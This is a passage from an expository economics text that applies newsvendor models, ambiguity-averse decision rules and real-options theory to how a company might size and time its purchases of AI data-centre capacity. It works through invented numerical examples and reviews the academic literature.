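Capacity and money are in units of $100 billion. The company orders an amount q now. When the capacity arrives, demand will be either 1 (slow) or 5 (fast), and q can be anything from 1 to 5. Each unit that customers use earns 0.5 after costs, and each unused unit loses 1, its full cost. If demand is fast, each unit of demand that the company cannot serve also costs it 0.5 in lost position, because those customers sign with a rival. Profit is therefore

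Fast: 0.5q − 0.5(5 − q) = q − 2.5

Slow: 0.5 − (q − 1) = 1.5 − q

| Order | Profit if demand is fast | Profit if demand is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −3.5 |

Each extra unit raises profit by 1 in the fast case and lowers it by 1 in the slow case, counting lost position as money. Ordering nothing wouldn't protect the company, because it would lose 2.5 in position if demand were fast.

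### The Bayesian order

With p for the probability of fast demand, expected profit is

p(q − 2.5) + (1 − p)(1.5 − q) = (2p − 1)q + 1.5 − 4p

Only the first term depends on how many units the company orders. If p is below 0.5, each extra unit lowers expected profit, so a risk-neutral Bayesian company orders 1 unit. If p is above 0.5, it orders 5. At exactly 0.5, every order gives the same expected profit.

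Reveliotis proves in *Optimal order sizing for the newsvendor model with discrete demand* that a risk-neutral buyer never needs to order an amount between two possible levels of demand. This makes the Bayesian company's order very sensitive to its beliefs near the threshold. If one company puts the chance of fast demand at 49% and another puts it at 51%, their orders differ by $400 billion.

Now suppose the company considers every probability from 0.2 to 0.7 reasonable. If it averages the two ends, it gets 0.45 and orders 1, which is a baseline for comparing the other rules.

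### Maxmin, smooth ambiguity and the multiplier rule

A maxmin company values each order at its lowest expected profit. For orders below 2, the fast case is worse, so the company uses the highest probability of that case, 0.7. Expected profit is then 0.4q − 1.3, which rises with q. For orders above 2, the slow case is worse, so the company uses the lowest probability of the fast case, 0.2. Expected profit is then 0.7 − 0.6q, which falls with q. The company therefore orders 2 and loses 0.5 in either case, so its expected profit at that order doesn't depend on the probability.

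Ambiguity aversion has doubled the company's order from $100 billion to $200 billion, although the company is no more optimistic than before. Under the 45% estimate, this caution lowers expected profit by $10 billion, from −$40 billion to −$50 billion.

The maxmin company's order depends mainly on whether its range of probabilities includes values on both sides of 0.5. If it does, the company orders 2, even if the range is as narrow as 0.49 to 0.51. If every probability is below 0.5, it orders 1, like the Bayesian, and if every probability is above 0.5, it orders 5.

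The smooth ambiguity rule changes the order more gradually. Suppose the company gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.7 and uses the exponential form from the previous section. Expected profit is 0.7 − 0.6q under the first prior and 0.4q − 1.3 under the second. At the best order, the harm from one more unit under the first prior balances the benefit under the second:

0.6 × e^(−α(0.7 − 0.6q)) = 0.4 × e^(−α(0.4q − 1.3))

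Taking logarithms gives α(2 − q) = log 1.5, so

q = 2 − 0.405/α, but never below 1

The company orders 1 when α is 0.405 or less, 1.59 when α is 1, and 1.90 when α is 4. As α grows, the order approaches the maxmin order of 2.

For the multiplier rule, let the reference model put the chance of fast demand at 0.45, with θ as the penalty for moving away from it. The best order is

q = 2 − (θ/2) × log(0.55/0.45), or about 2 − 0.1θ, and again never below 1

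At θ = 1 the company orders 1.90, and at θ = 5 it orders 1.50. If θ is about 10 or more, it trusts its reference model enough to order 1. Whenever the order is above 1, the imaginary opponent chooses a probability of exactly 0.5, only five percentage points from the reference model's. A small doubt about the model can therefore change the order greatly when the company starts near the threshold.

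A risk-averse Bayesian company places the same order as the multiplier company if it gives fast demand a 45% chance and its utility of profit is −e^(−profit/θ). An order of 2 yields the same profit in both cases, which removes both risk and ambiguity, so dislike of either pulls the order towards 2.

### Minimax regret

In the fast case the best order would have been 5, so a company that ordered q has a regret of 5 − q. In the slow case the best order would have been 1, so the regret is q − 1. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at q = 3.

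Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, present minimax regret as a way to avoid two extremes. Maxmin is based only on the worst case, and "maximax" only on the best. A maximax company would order 5 here, so the regret order of 3 falls between the maxmin and maximax orders.

This calculation ignores the range of probabilities. The company could instead measure regret against a rival that knows the true probability of fast demand but not the outcome. *The price of information* (2006) defines regret this way, as the opportunity cost of not having full information about demand. If the true probability is 0.7, the informed rival orders 5 and expects to earn 0.4(5 − q) more than the company. If it is 0.2, the rival orders 1 and expects to earn 0.6(q − 1) more. These are the largest gaps on each side, so the company minimizes its maximum regret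 by ordering q = 2.6, where they are equal. This order is lower than the one that ignores the probabilities because 0.2 is further from the threshold than 0.7.

### How loss of position changes the order

Suppose that unmet demand costs the company only the missed sales. Profit in the fast case becomes 0.5q, while profit in the slow case is still 1.5 − q. At an order of 1, the company earns 0.5 either way. At any larger order the slow case is worse, so the maxmin company uses 0.2 as the probability of the fast case. Its expected profit is then 1.2 − 0.7q, and it orders 1. The regret from ordering too little falls by half, to 0.5(5 − q), and equals the regret from ordering too much, q − 1, at an order of about 2.33.

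| Rule | Order with loss of position | Order without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral Bayesian, p = 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Maxmin, probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Smooth ambiguity, α = 1 | 1.59 | 1 |
| Multiplier, reference 0.45, θ = 1 | 1.90 | 1 |
| Minimax regret, no probabilities | 3 | 2.33 |
| Minimax regret, probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7 | 2.60 | 1.27 |

If there is no loss of position, fast demand is never the bad outcome, so maxmin, smooth ambiguity and the multiplier rule never lead a company to order more than a risk-neutral Bayesian would with the average or reference probability. They can lead it to order much less. A Bayesian company that puts the chance of fast demand at 70% would order 5, while a maxmin company that considers any chance from 20% to 70% possible would order 1.

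This case resembles many investment models, in which good news about the market is always good news for the firm. In *Assessing Capital Investment Strategy with Convex Adjustment Cost under Ambiguity*, Imai and Tsujimura (2022) use robust control to study a firm that is unsure about the future price of its output, and find that this ambiguity makes firms more cautious about investing.

A company afraid of its rivals does not always respond to ambiguity by ordering more, because a greater fear of rivals also makes the Bayesian company order more, and that company may already be ordering 5. Let b be the loss of position for each missing unit. The Bayesian company then orders 5 if p is above 1/(1.5 + b). A maxmin company whose range includes that threshold orders (1.5 + 5b)/(1.5 + b), the amount that makes the two profits equal.

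| Loss of position per missing unit | Bayesian threshold | Bayesian order, p = 0.45 | Maxmin order, 0.2 to 0.7 | Minimax regret order, no probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 40% | 5 | 2.60 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 29% | 5 | 3.29 | 3.86 |

A larger loss of position never lowers an order in the table. But when the loss rises from 0.5 to 1, ambiguity aversion goes from raising the order to lowering it. At a loss of 1, the Bayesian company orders 5, and ambiguity aversion reduces the order to 2.60.

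Whether maxmin raises or lowers the order depends on whether fast or slow demand would hurt the company more at its Bayesian order. Fast demand would hurt more at an order of 1 with b = 0.5, so maxmin raises the order, while slow demand would hurt more at an order of 5, so maxmin lowers it. Optimism has a similar effect. With the original payoffs, a company that gives equal weight to 0.4 and 0.7 would order 5 if it averaged them, but 2 under maxmin. Ambiguity aversion therefore leads confident companies to buy less and doubtful ones to buy more, provided that the doubtful ones have a position to lose.

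Loss aversion can have a similar effect. Wang and Webster (2009), in *The loss-averse newsvendor problem*, study a buyer who knows the odds but gives a loss more weight than an equal gain. This buyer may order more than a risk-neutral one if the cost of running short is high enough.

### Scarf's rule

In practice, demand can take many values, and the company may know only its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The economist Herbert Scarf worked out the maxmin order for this case in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958). The set of priors contains every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

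Let o be the cost of one unused unit and u the cost of one missing unit, including both the missed profit and any loss of position. The buyer wants to minimise

o × E[unused units] + u × E[missing units]

Unused units minus missing units always equal q minus demand, so this cost is the same as

o(q − μ) + (u + o) × E[missing units]

The only unknown is how many units the buyer should expect to be short. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) gives the largest value that is possible for a given mean and spread:

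½ × [√(σ² + (q − μ)²) + μ − q]

Expected shortage reaches this value when demand is always the same distance from the order, sometimes above it and sometimes below. The worst-case distribution therefore has just two levels of demand, which move when the order changes. Putting the worst value into the cost and minimising over q gives Scarf's rule:

q = μ + (σ/2) × (√(u/o) − √(o/u))

The buyer orders more than mean demand if a missing unit causes a larger loss than an unused one (u > o), and less if it causes a smaller loss. In both cases, a wider spread of demand moves the order further from the mean. With the invented payoffs, the company loses 0.5 in profit and 0.5 in position for each missing unit. This equals the loss from an unused unit, so it orders exactly the mean. If a shortage didn't affect position, u would fall to 0.5 and the company would order about 0.35 standard deviations below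 the mean.

Scarf's original problem has no separate penalty for unmet demand. Alfares and Elmorra added one in *The distribution-free newsboy problem*, arguing that unmet demand always carries some penalty. When mean demand is known, this penalty is simply added to u.

The formula stops applying when the spread is very large. Demand can't be negative, so a large spread around a fixed mean allows a high chance of no demand, balanced by a small chance of enormous demand. *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information* (Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual correction, which is to order nothing if o/(u + o) is greater than μ²/(μ² + σ²). When u and o are equal, the order drops from the mean to zero as the standard deviation passes the mean. A company that fears losing position might still order nothing, because in the worst case the chance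 of no demand is more than half.

### Regret when the mean and spread are known

Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, apply minimax regret to the same problem. They choose the order that minimizes the largest possible gap between the buyer's expected profit and what a buyer who knew the demand distribution would expect to earn. They recommend the approach for problems that need a "robust but not conservative" solution.

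If the buyer knows only the lowest and highest possible demand, the order is simple to find. The largest regret from ordering too little is u × (highest − q), and the largest from ordering too much is o × (q − lowest). Setting them equal gives

q = (u × highest + o × lowest)/(u + o)

If demand can fall anywhere between 1 and 5, this still gives 3 with loss of position and 2.33 without it, because the largest regrets occur at the ends of that range.

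If the buyer instead knows the mean and standard deviation, there is no such short formula. Andersson and colleagues set out the equation that Perakis and Roels derived. One side is the largest regret from ordering too little, which falls as q rises, and the other is the largest regret from ordering too much, which rises with q. A computer can quickly find the order that makes them equal. The table shows the results for another invented case, with mean demand of 3, a standard deviation of 1, and a cost of 1 for each unused unit. The last column is for a risk-neutral Bayesian who believes that demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that mean and standard deviation.

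| Loss of position per missing unit | Total cost of a missing unit | Scarf's rule | Minimax regret | Bayesian with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.35 | 3.28 | 3.43 |

In both the first and last rows, ambiguity aversion keeps the company's order closer to mean demand than the Bayesian order is. In the last row, Scarf's rule gives 3.35, which is above the mean but below the Bayesian's 3.43. In the first row, it gives an order below the mean but above the Bayesian order. If the Bayesian assumes normally distributed demand, Scarf's order is farther from the mean than the Bayesian order only when one kind of mistake costs more than about seven times as much as the other.

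The differences between the columns are also small because knowing the mean removes much of the ambiguity. In the two-level example, they are larger, and a company might order 1, 2 or 3 depending on its rule. The mean is in dispute for AI capacity, so the two-level example is probably the better guide to how much the choice of rule can matter.

### When the mean is also unknown

Scarf's rule can also be applied when the buyer knows only a range for the mean and a range for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues, citing work by Karthik Natarajan and others, show that the maxmin buyer should then use the lowest mean and the highest variance.

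This shortcut assumes that unmet demand costs the buyer nothing beyond the missed sales. Under that assumption, higher demand never reduces profit, so the lowest mean is always the worst case. If unmet demand also causes loss of position, high demand can hurt a company with little capacity, and using the lowest mean may make it order too little even by its own maxmin standard. In the two-level example with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7, mean demand ranges from 1.8 to 3.8. A company that used only the lowest mean, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2, would order 1 instead of the maxmin order of 2.

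Liu and colleagues also study a buyer who fears that her estimates of the mean and spread are wrong. They adapt the rule for misspecified models from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, and find that this extra caution never raises the order above Scarf's. It can make the buyer order less when the selling price rises, or when demand becomes more variable and the profit margin is high, whereas both changes would raise the order under Scarf's rule. But their buyer also faces no loss of position, so these findings may not apply to a company that fears both high and low demand.

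Risk aversion can also be added to Scarf's rule, but earlier models gave conflicting results about its effect. In a model that judged each order by the average of its worst outcomes, greater risk aversion always reduced the recommended order, while in one that penalised the standard deviation of profit, it could increase the order when stock was expensive. Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, attribute the second result to a flaw in using standard deviation to measure risk. With the measures they prefer, a more risk-averse buyer orders less when leftover stock is expensive but may order more when it is cheap, even without a separate penalty for running short.

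### Whether the worst case deserves so much weight

Critics of Scarf's rule object to its worst-case distribution, in which demand has exactly two possible levels that depend on how much the company ordered. Demand for computing capacity is unlikely to behave this way. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) quotes Wang, Glynn and Ye, who call such distributions "often unrealistic".

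An unrealistic worst case can still lead to a sensible order. Scarf compared his rule with a normal approximation to a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent purchases, and found similar orders over a wide range of costs. If demand has a mean and variance of 50, and a missing unit costs nine times as much as an unused one, Scarf's rule gives an order of 59.4 and the approximation gives 59.1. Wang, Glynn and Ye found larger differences when demand follows an exponential distribution, in which low demand is common and very high demand is rare. If mean demand is again 50 and the two costs are equal, Scarf's rule gives an order of 50, while a buyer who knows the distribution would order 34.7.

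Andersson and colleagues object more broadly that a shop in California could protect itself against a catastrophic earthquake by ordering no stock, but most shopkeepers would accept that risk. They suggest that the buyer use the maximum entropy distribution, which adds as little information as possible to the mean and spread, and then order as a Bayesian would. They compared the losses from this method with those from Scarf's rule and minimax regret on large samples of randomly drawn demand distributions. Maximum entropy did considerably better on average. It also usually did better at the 95th and 99th percentiles of loss, where a cautious rule would be expected to have the advantage.

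Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on how they drew the demand distributions. There is no standard way to decide how likely one distribution is compared with another, and Scarf's rule would do better on a sample made up mostly of his worst cases. A company that had a good way to draw the sample could average over it and would no longer face ambiguity. The test is therefore stronger evidence for a shop selling many ordinary products than for a company making one very large order. Still, it shows that planning for the worst distribution does not necessarily limit losses in the bad cases a company is likely to meet.

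The choice between Scarf's rule and a Bayesian rule may also matter less than it appears. Liu and colleagues report work by Bikramjit Das and others showing that a Bayesian who believed in one particular heavy-tailed distribution would place the same order as a buyer who follows Scarf's rule, whatever the costs. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme demand is much more common than under a bell curve.

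### Simplifications in the example

The two-level example treats several uncertain quantities as known. The most important is probably the loss of position, since nobody can look up how many customers a company would permanently lose by running short. Suppose this loss could be anything from 0 to 1 for each missing unit. A maxmin company would use 1, the worst value whenever it is short of capacity, and would order 2.60 instead of 2. Doubt about how much damage rivals could do therefore raises the company's order even if its probabilities for demand stay the same.

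The order also depends on how much the company can recover from spare capacity. If it could rent out unused units and lose only 0.5 on each, the maxmin order would rise from 2 to 2.33. The Bayesian threshold would fall to one third, so the company that averages its probabilities to 0.45 would switch its order from 1 to 5. In this case too, ambiguity aversion would reduce the order, although it raised the order when unused units were a total loss.

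The size of the fast case, which describes customer demand and not the capability of AI systems, is also a guess. If fast demand were 9 instead of 5, and the company could order that much, the maxmin order would rise to 3 and the regret order to 5, while the Bayesian company with p = 0.45 would still order 1. An analyst can therefore raise the order under the maxmin or regret rule by adding a more extreme scenario, without arguing that fast demand is more likely.

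The example assumes that suppliers deliver everything on time. Chen and Xie study a buyer who is unsure about both demand and how much of the order will arrive, which is closer to Microsoft's position when its outside suppliers were late. The example also ignores how companies learn about demand. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) studies a seller whose sales records hide unmet demand. A cloud company that sells all its capacity has the same difficulty, because its sales show only that demand was at least that high.

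In the example, money has the same value whether the company is rich or nearly bankrupt. A real company might survive a loss of 0.5 but not one of 3.5, which would be a reason to avoid ordering 5 even if it were confident of fast demand.

The example covers only one company placing one order. *A two-player newsvendor game with competition on demand under ambiguity* (2025) models two sellers who each choose an order for the same uncertain market. When a company has a rival, its loss of position depends partly on how much the rival has ordered. A company may also be able to order some capacity now and more later, in which case the cost of waiting also affects the first order.

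## When to commit: waiting, construction time, rivals and stages

Unlike the newsvendor, who places one order on one date, a company buying computing capacity can usually delay its order. If it cannot recover its money after building, being able to wait for more information has value. Economists call the right to build later a real option, after financial options, which let their owner buy a share at a set price but don't require it.

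### The option to wait

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, working paper 2002, published 2007) illustrates the option to wait with a two-year example. A company can build a plant this year or next year at the same cost. There will be either a boom or a slump next year, and a plant built then would pay for itself only in a boom. If the company waits, it gives up this year's profit but can avoid building if there is a slump.

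As an invented example, suppose the plant costs 100 and earns 20 this year. Next year it earns 180 in a boom or 60 in a slump, and after that it earns nothing. The interest rate is 10%, and p is the chance of a boom.

Build now = 20 − 100 + [180p + 60(1 − p)]/1.10

Wait = p × (180 − 100)/1.10

| Case | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Boom has a 50% chance | 29.1 | 36.4 |
| Boom has a chance of 40% to 60%, maxmin rule | 18.2 | 29.1 |
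| Boom has a 50% chance, next year's profit is 200 or 40 | 29.1 | 45.5 |

Building now is profitable in every case, but waiting is better. Ambiguity about the boom lowers the value of both plans, because a 40% chance of a boom is the worst case for both. It lowers the value of building now by more, because building now earns 120 more in a boom than in a slump, while waiting earns 80 more. The advantage of waiting therefore grows from 7.3 to 10.9.

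A wider spread of profits with known odds also favours waiting, but for another reason. The company that waits gains from the better boom and avoids building in the worse slump. Both risk and ambiguity therefore lead the company to wait, but risk raises the value of the right to build, while ambiguity lowers it.

### When growth is known only within a band

Nishimura and Ozaki then let the company build at any date. The project's profit follows geometric Brownian motion, which means it fluctuates at random around a growth trend. The company knows the volatility σ, which measures the size of the fluctuations. It knows only that the growth rate lies between μ − κσ and μ + κσ, where μ is the company's central estimate and κ measures the ambiguity. A maxmin company values the project as if profit will always grow at the lowest rate, μ − κσ.

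It is reasonable to treat growth as more doubtful than volatility. Frequent observations of a profit stream soon give a good estimate of its volatility, but estimating its growth rate takes a long record. After T years, the standard error of the estimated growth rate is σ/√T, where σ is annual volatility. With volatility of 30%, the standard error is six percentage points after 25 years and three after 100.

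Let m be the lowest growth rate, I the cost of building, and ρ the company's discount rate, which must be higher than μ. If current profit is π, the company values the finished project at π/(ρ − m). It builds when this value reaches V*, or equivalently when current profit reaches π*:

m = μ − κσ

V* = I × γ/(γ − 1)

π* = (ρ − m) × V*

γ = ½ − m/σ² + √[(m/σ² − ½)² + 2ρ/σ²]

The number γ is always above 1. The closer it is to 1, the more the option to wait is worth and the further the project's value must rise above its cost before the company builds.

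This example uses a discount rate of 12%, a central growth estimate of 4% and volatility of 30%. Setting κ at 0.1 gives a band of growth rates from 1% to 7%. The table shows the results per unit of cost and includes a case with higher volatility for comparison. The last column is the value of the right to build when current profit is 0.10.

| Case | Required project value | Required current profit | Value of the right to build |
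|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 4%, volatility 30% | 2.45 | 0.196 | 0.47 |
| Growth 1% to 7%, volatility 30% | 1.94 | 0.213 | 0.20 |
| Growth 4%, volatility 40% | 3.00 | 0.240 | 0.54 |

Ambiguity lowers the required project value from 2.45 to 1.94 times cost but raises the required profit from 0.196 to 0.213. This happens because ambiguity also lowers the value a company assigns to a given profit. If current profit is 0.20, a company sure of 4% growth values the project at 2.50 times its cost and builds. A company with the band values the same project at 1.82 times its cost and waits until that value reaches 1.94. Since both companies see the same profit, the one with the lower profit threshold builds first.

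Ambiguity raises the required profit by making the project look much worse, and lowers it by making waiting somewhat less attractive. If the company had to build now or never, it would need a profit of 0.08 with known growth and 0.11 with the band, an increase of more than a third. The option to wait multiplies these figures by 2.45 and 1.94, giving 0.196 and 0.213. The first effect is therefore slightly stronger, but the resulting delay is modest, since profit growing steadily at 4% would take about two years to rise from 0.196 to 0.213.

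Schröder points out in *Investment under Ambiguity with the Best and Worst in Mind* that the model leaves no room for learning about growth. The growth rate can be anywhere in the band at any moment, whatever it was before, so the company can't infer it from past profits and the band never narrows. This omission may not matter much for a growth rate, because a few more years of noisy profits would teach the company little anyway. It matters more when the company is waiting to find out whether AI systems can do a particular job, because it might learn that within a year.

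Schröder's main objection is that real entrepreneurs are rarely as pessimistic as the maxmin rule. He gives a weight w to the best growth rate in the band and 1 − w to the worst:

Project value = π × [w/(ρ − highest growth) + (1 − w)/(ρ − lowest growth)]

In the example, each unit of current profit is worth 20 at the highest growth rate, 9.1 at the lowest and 12.5 at the central rate of 4%. A company that puts more than about 31% of the weight on the best case therefore values the project more highly than a company sure of 4% growth would. This result applies when the company must either build now or never build. When the company can also wait, Schröder could solve only special cases, because a company that puts weight on both the best and worst cases will generally not stick to its own plans.

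Roubaud, Lapied and Kast (2010), in *Real Options under Ambiguity*, repeat the criticism that the maxmin rule does not separate ambiguity from the dislike of it. They use a different model, in which a firm can either dislike ambiguity or like it, and find that disliking ambiguity may delay building while liking it leads the firm to build sooner.

### Whether building ends the ambiguity

Nishimura and Ozaki found the opposite effect in an earlier model of job search, where ambiguity about future offers led workers to accept a job sooner. The results differ because a worker who takes a job at a fixed wage no longer faces unknown offers, while a company that builds a plant takes on unknown profits. Miao and Wang, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2004, published in 2011), put both results into one framework by distinguishing ambiguity about what happens while a person waits from ambiguity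 about what she gets when she stops.

In one of their examples, a project costs 145 and is worth 100 today. Its value rises or falls by half in each of two periods, and an investor who builds receives the current value at once. Money one period later is worth a fifth as much, an extreme discount chosen for illustration. Suppose the value has risen to 150. Building now yields 5. If the investor waits and the value rises again to 225, building then yields 80. With a 50% chance of a rise, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, so she waits. If she thinks the chance could be either 50% or 25%, under the maxmin rule she uses 25%, which makes waiting worth 4, so she builds. Ambiguity makes her build sooner because it affects only the payoff from waiting.

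Miao and Wang also compare a project that pays out all at once with one that earns profits for years. Each year the company sees a new number x. It has a distribution in mind for x, but gives weight ε to the possibility that the draws come from some other distribution. In the worst case, x then takes its lowest possible value. Suppose the company's distribution makes x equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and money received a year later is worth 90% as much. The table shows how high x must be before the company builds. In the middle column, x is the project's whole value and building costs 1. In the last column, x is the current year's profit, a new x is drawn every later year, and building costs 10.

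| Doubt about the distribution (ε) | Value paid at once | Profits in every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.91 |

A company that receives a project's value at once builds when that value reaches a threshold, and doubt about the distribution lowers this threshold slightly. If profits instead arrive over many years, the company waits for current profit to reach a threshold, which the same doubt raises considerably. If the company has no confidence in the distribution, waiting has no value and the company builds as soon as the project breaks even in the worst case.

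A company that runs its own data centre and sells computing by the hour fits the last column. A developer that leases a finished data centre to one tenant for many years at a fixed rent is closer to the middle column, because signing the lease settles most of its uncertainty, apart from whether the tenant will pay. The same ambiguity about AI demand could therefore lead the company selling by the hour to commit later and the developer to commit sooner.

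### Projects that wear out

Nishimura and Ozaki's main result assumes that profits last forever, so the growth rate has a large influence. Trojanowska and Kort (2010), in *The Worst Case for Real Options*, study a project with a limited life and show that ambiguity aversion can speed up investment in the short run. According to *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest*, both pairs use cash flow as the underlying variable, so a difference between measuring profit and measuring project value does not explain why their results differ.

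A small change to the earlier example shows why a project's life matters. If the project runs for L years after the company builds it, its value is

π/(ρ − m) × (1 − e^(−(ρ − m)L))

The required project value does not change, but the profit needed to reach it does.

| Project life | Required profit, growth 4% | Required profit, growth 1% to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.514 | 0.441 |
| 15 years | 0.281 | 0.264 |
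| 30 years | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| No end | 0.196 | 0.213 |

Ambiguity lowers the required profit for projects that last less than about 24 years and raises it for longer ones. Slow growth has little time to hurt a short project, so pessimism about growth barely lowers the project's value. The same pessimism still makes waiting less attractive, and for short projects this effect is larger.

By this calculation, ambiguity about growth would make a company quicker to buy chips that last six years for a building it already has, and slower to put up another building that may stand for thirty. But the calculation assumes that the project costs the same whenever the company builds it. If next year's chips are much better for the money, the company has a reason to wait that is unrelated to ambiguity.

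### Construction time

A data centre earns nothing while the company is building it. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, adds such a delay to the case where the investor receives a single payoff. Without a delay, ambiguity speeds up this kind of investment, as in Miao and Wang's example. With a delay of δ years, the investor still faces the unknown growth rate after committing. Her threshold is the payoff's value on the day she decides:

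Threshold with delay = threshold without delay × e^(−mδ)

If the lowest growth rate m is positive, the payoff should grow during construction, so the investor can commit at a lower value. Ambiguity reduces the growth she counts on. Delaney proves that for any delay, enough ambiguity raises the value at which she commits above that of an investor who faces neither delay nor ambiguity.

In her model, the investor pays the cost when the project opens. Companies usually pay for much of a data centre earlier, so the table below also gives the threshold for an investor who pays everything at the start. The table uses the earlier numbers and gives thresholds per unit of cost.

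| Construction time | Pays on opening, growth 4% | Pays on opening, growth 1% to 7% | Pays at the start, growth 4% | Pays at the start, growth 1% to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 1.94 |
| 2 years | 2.26 | 1.90 | 2.88 | 2.41 |
| 10 years | 1.64 | 1.75 | 5.45 | 5.82 |

Construction time lowers the threshold for an investor who pays on opening and raises it for one who pays at the start. In both cases, ambiguity raises the threshold only if construction takes more than about 7.8 years. Few data centres take that long to build, though some do if the wait for a grid connection is included. Delaney's reversal of the usual result is therefore correct but probably uncommon for a single payoff with a moderate band. Her stronger claim, that the threshold can rise above its level with neither delay nor ambiguity, holds only if the band is wide enough to include falling values.

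For a project that earns profits over many years, construction time strengthens the effect of ambiguity. If the company pays at the start and builds for two years, the required profit is 0.230 with known growth and 0.265 with the band, an increase of 15%. The increase is 9% when the plant opens at once.

None of these calculations includes the profit a company loses by opening late. Uncertainty usually delays investment, but *Investment Lags* (1996), by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, showed that long construction times can weaken or even reverse this effect, because a company that waits for good news may miss the good years. Suppose the plant in the two-year example takes a year to build, so the company has to start before it knows whether there will be a boom. With a 50% chance of a boom, building now is worth 9.1, while waiting is worth nothing because a plant begun next year opens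 too late.

A maxmin company that puts the chance of a boom between 40% and 60% values building now at −1.8, so it stays out. But if missing a boom would cost it 30 in lost position, staying out is worth −16.4, and it builds. It values each option at the worst probability for that option, which is 40% for building and 60% for staying out. Construction time makes the decision of when to build much more like the newsvendor's decision of how much to order.

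### A rival who may build first

Hellmann and Thijssen (2015), in *Ambiguity in a Real Option Game*, model the threat from a rival directly. Two companies can each build one project, and their profits rise and fall with the same market demand. One company knows only a range for demand growth and follows the maxmin rule. Its rival assumes a single growth rate but may face higher building costs. Whichever builds first has the market to itself until the other builds.

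The lowest growth rate is not always the worst one for the company that leads. Slow growth reduces its profit, while fast growth brings the rival into the market sooner. Let D₁ be the leader's profit per unit of demand when it is alone, and D₂ its profit after the rival arrives. The lowest growth rate is always the worst case if

(D₁ − D₂)/D₁ ≤ 1/γ

with γ calculated at that lowest rate. In the running example 1/γ is about 48%, so the usual assumption is safe as long as the rival would take less than 48% of the leader's profit. If the rival would take 60%, the worst case switches to the highest growth rate once demand passes about 73% of the level at which the rival would build.

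Hellmann and Thijssen find that a leader in no danger of losing the lead waits for the same level of demand as a company that has no rival and assumes the lowest growth rate, even if the leader fears fast growth. This threshold corresponds to the required profit in Nishimura and Ozaki's model, so ambiguity raises it. In the running example, the ambiguity-averse company wants to wait for a profit of 0.213 per unit of cost. A rival sure of 4% growth, with costs 5% higher, would wait only for 0.206 on the same scale, so it would prefer to build earlier despite its higher costs.

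If both companies would rather lead than follow, each has a reason to build just before the other. One of them then builds earlier than it would like, at the level of demand where its rival would do equally well leading or following. Without ambiguity, the company with lower costs always leads. In Hellmann and Thijssen's numerical results, a lower-cost company facing enough ambiguity can lose the lead to its higher-cost rival.

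Their model also includes a form of lost position, since a company that has not built may lose money after its rival builds, and this leads followers to build sooner. If the loss per unit of demand is half of what the follower would earn by building, a follower that is sure of the growth rate builds at two thirds of the demand it would require without that loss.

Hellmann and Thijssen state that the lowest growth rate is always the worst case for an ambiguity-averse follower, but they omit the proof. The claim is plausible if the follower earns nothing until it builds a plant. But if it is already losing money in proportion to demand, faster growth increases its losses, so the highest growth rate ought to be the worst case while demand is still low. A company that trails its rivals might then have more reason to hurry than their model implies.

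The model has only two companies, each with a single project, and only one of them faces ambiguity. It does show that competition and ambiguity aversion can push a company in opposite directions, because competition makes both companies move sooner while ambiguity makes one of them more reluctant than the other to go first.

### Building in stages

A company can also commit to part of its capacity and decide on the rest later. In Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, a firm can add any amount of capacity at any time but can never sell it. The best plan sets a minimum capacity for each level of demand, and the firm buys just enough to stay above it. When the firm faces a band of possible growth rates and uses the maxmin rule, it again assumes the lowest rate, and the wider the band, the less it builds. The firm loses nothing when it turns customers away,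 so it has no reason to fear high demand.

Ferrari and colleagues treat capacity as a single good, but a company buys the parts of a data centre at different times. Land, a power supply and the building shell have to come before the chips and tend to take longest, especially where a grid connection takes years. Amazon's lead times of 6 to 24 months give some idea of the spread.

Servers and networking gear come last and cost the most. They made up 65% of Alphabet's spending in one quarter, leaving about 35% for data centres and everything else. That spending covered many sites, some that Alphabet was just starting and some that it was refitting, so the split for a single new site could be quite different. Still, the figures suggest that a company can complete the slowest part of the work while committing perhaps a third of the money.

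In an invented example, a data centre costs 1, of which 0.35 is for the site and 0.65 is for the chips. When the site is ready, the company will learn whether demand is fast or slow.

- If it buys only the site now and demand is fast, it adds the chips and has a data centre worth 2.
- If it buys only the site and demand is slow, it sells the site for 0.15.
- If it buys everything now, the data centre opens sooner. It is worth 2.4 if demand is fast and 0.4 if demand is slow.
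- If it buys nothing and demand is fast, it loses 0.4 in position.

The table subtracts the costs.

| Purchase now | Fast demand | Slow demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.4 | 0 |
| Site only | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Site and chips | 1.4 | −0.6 |

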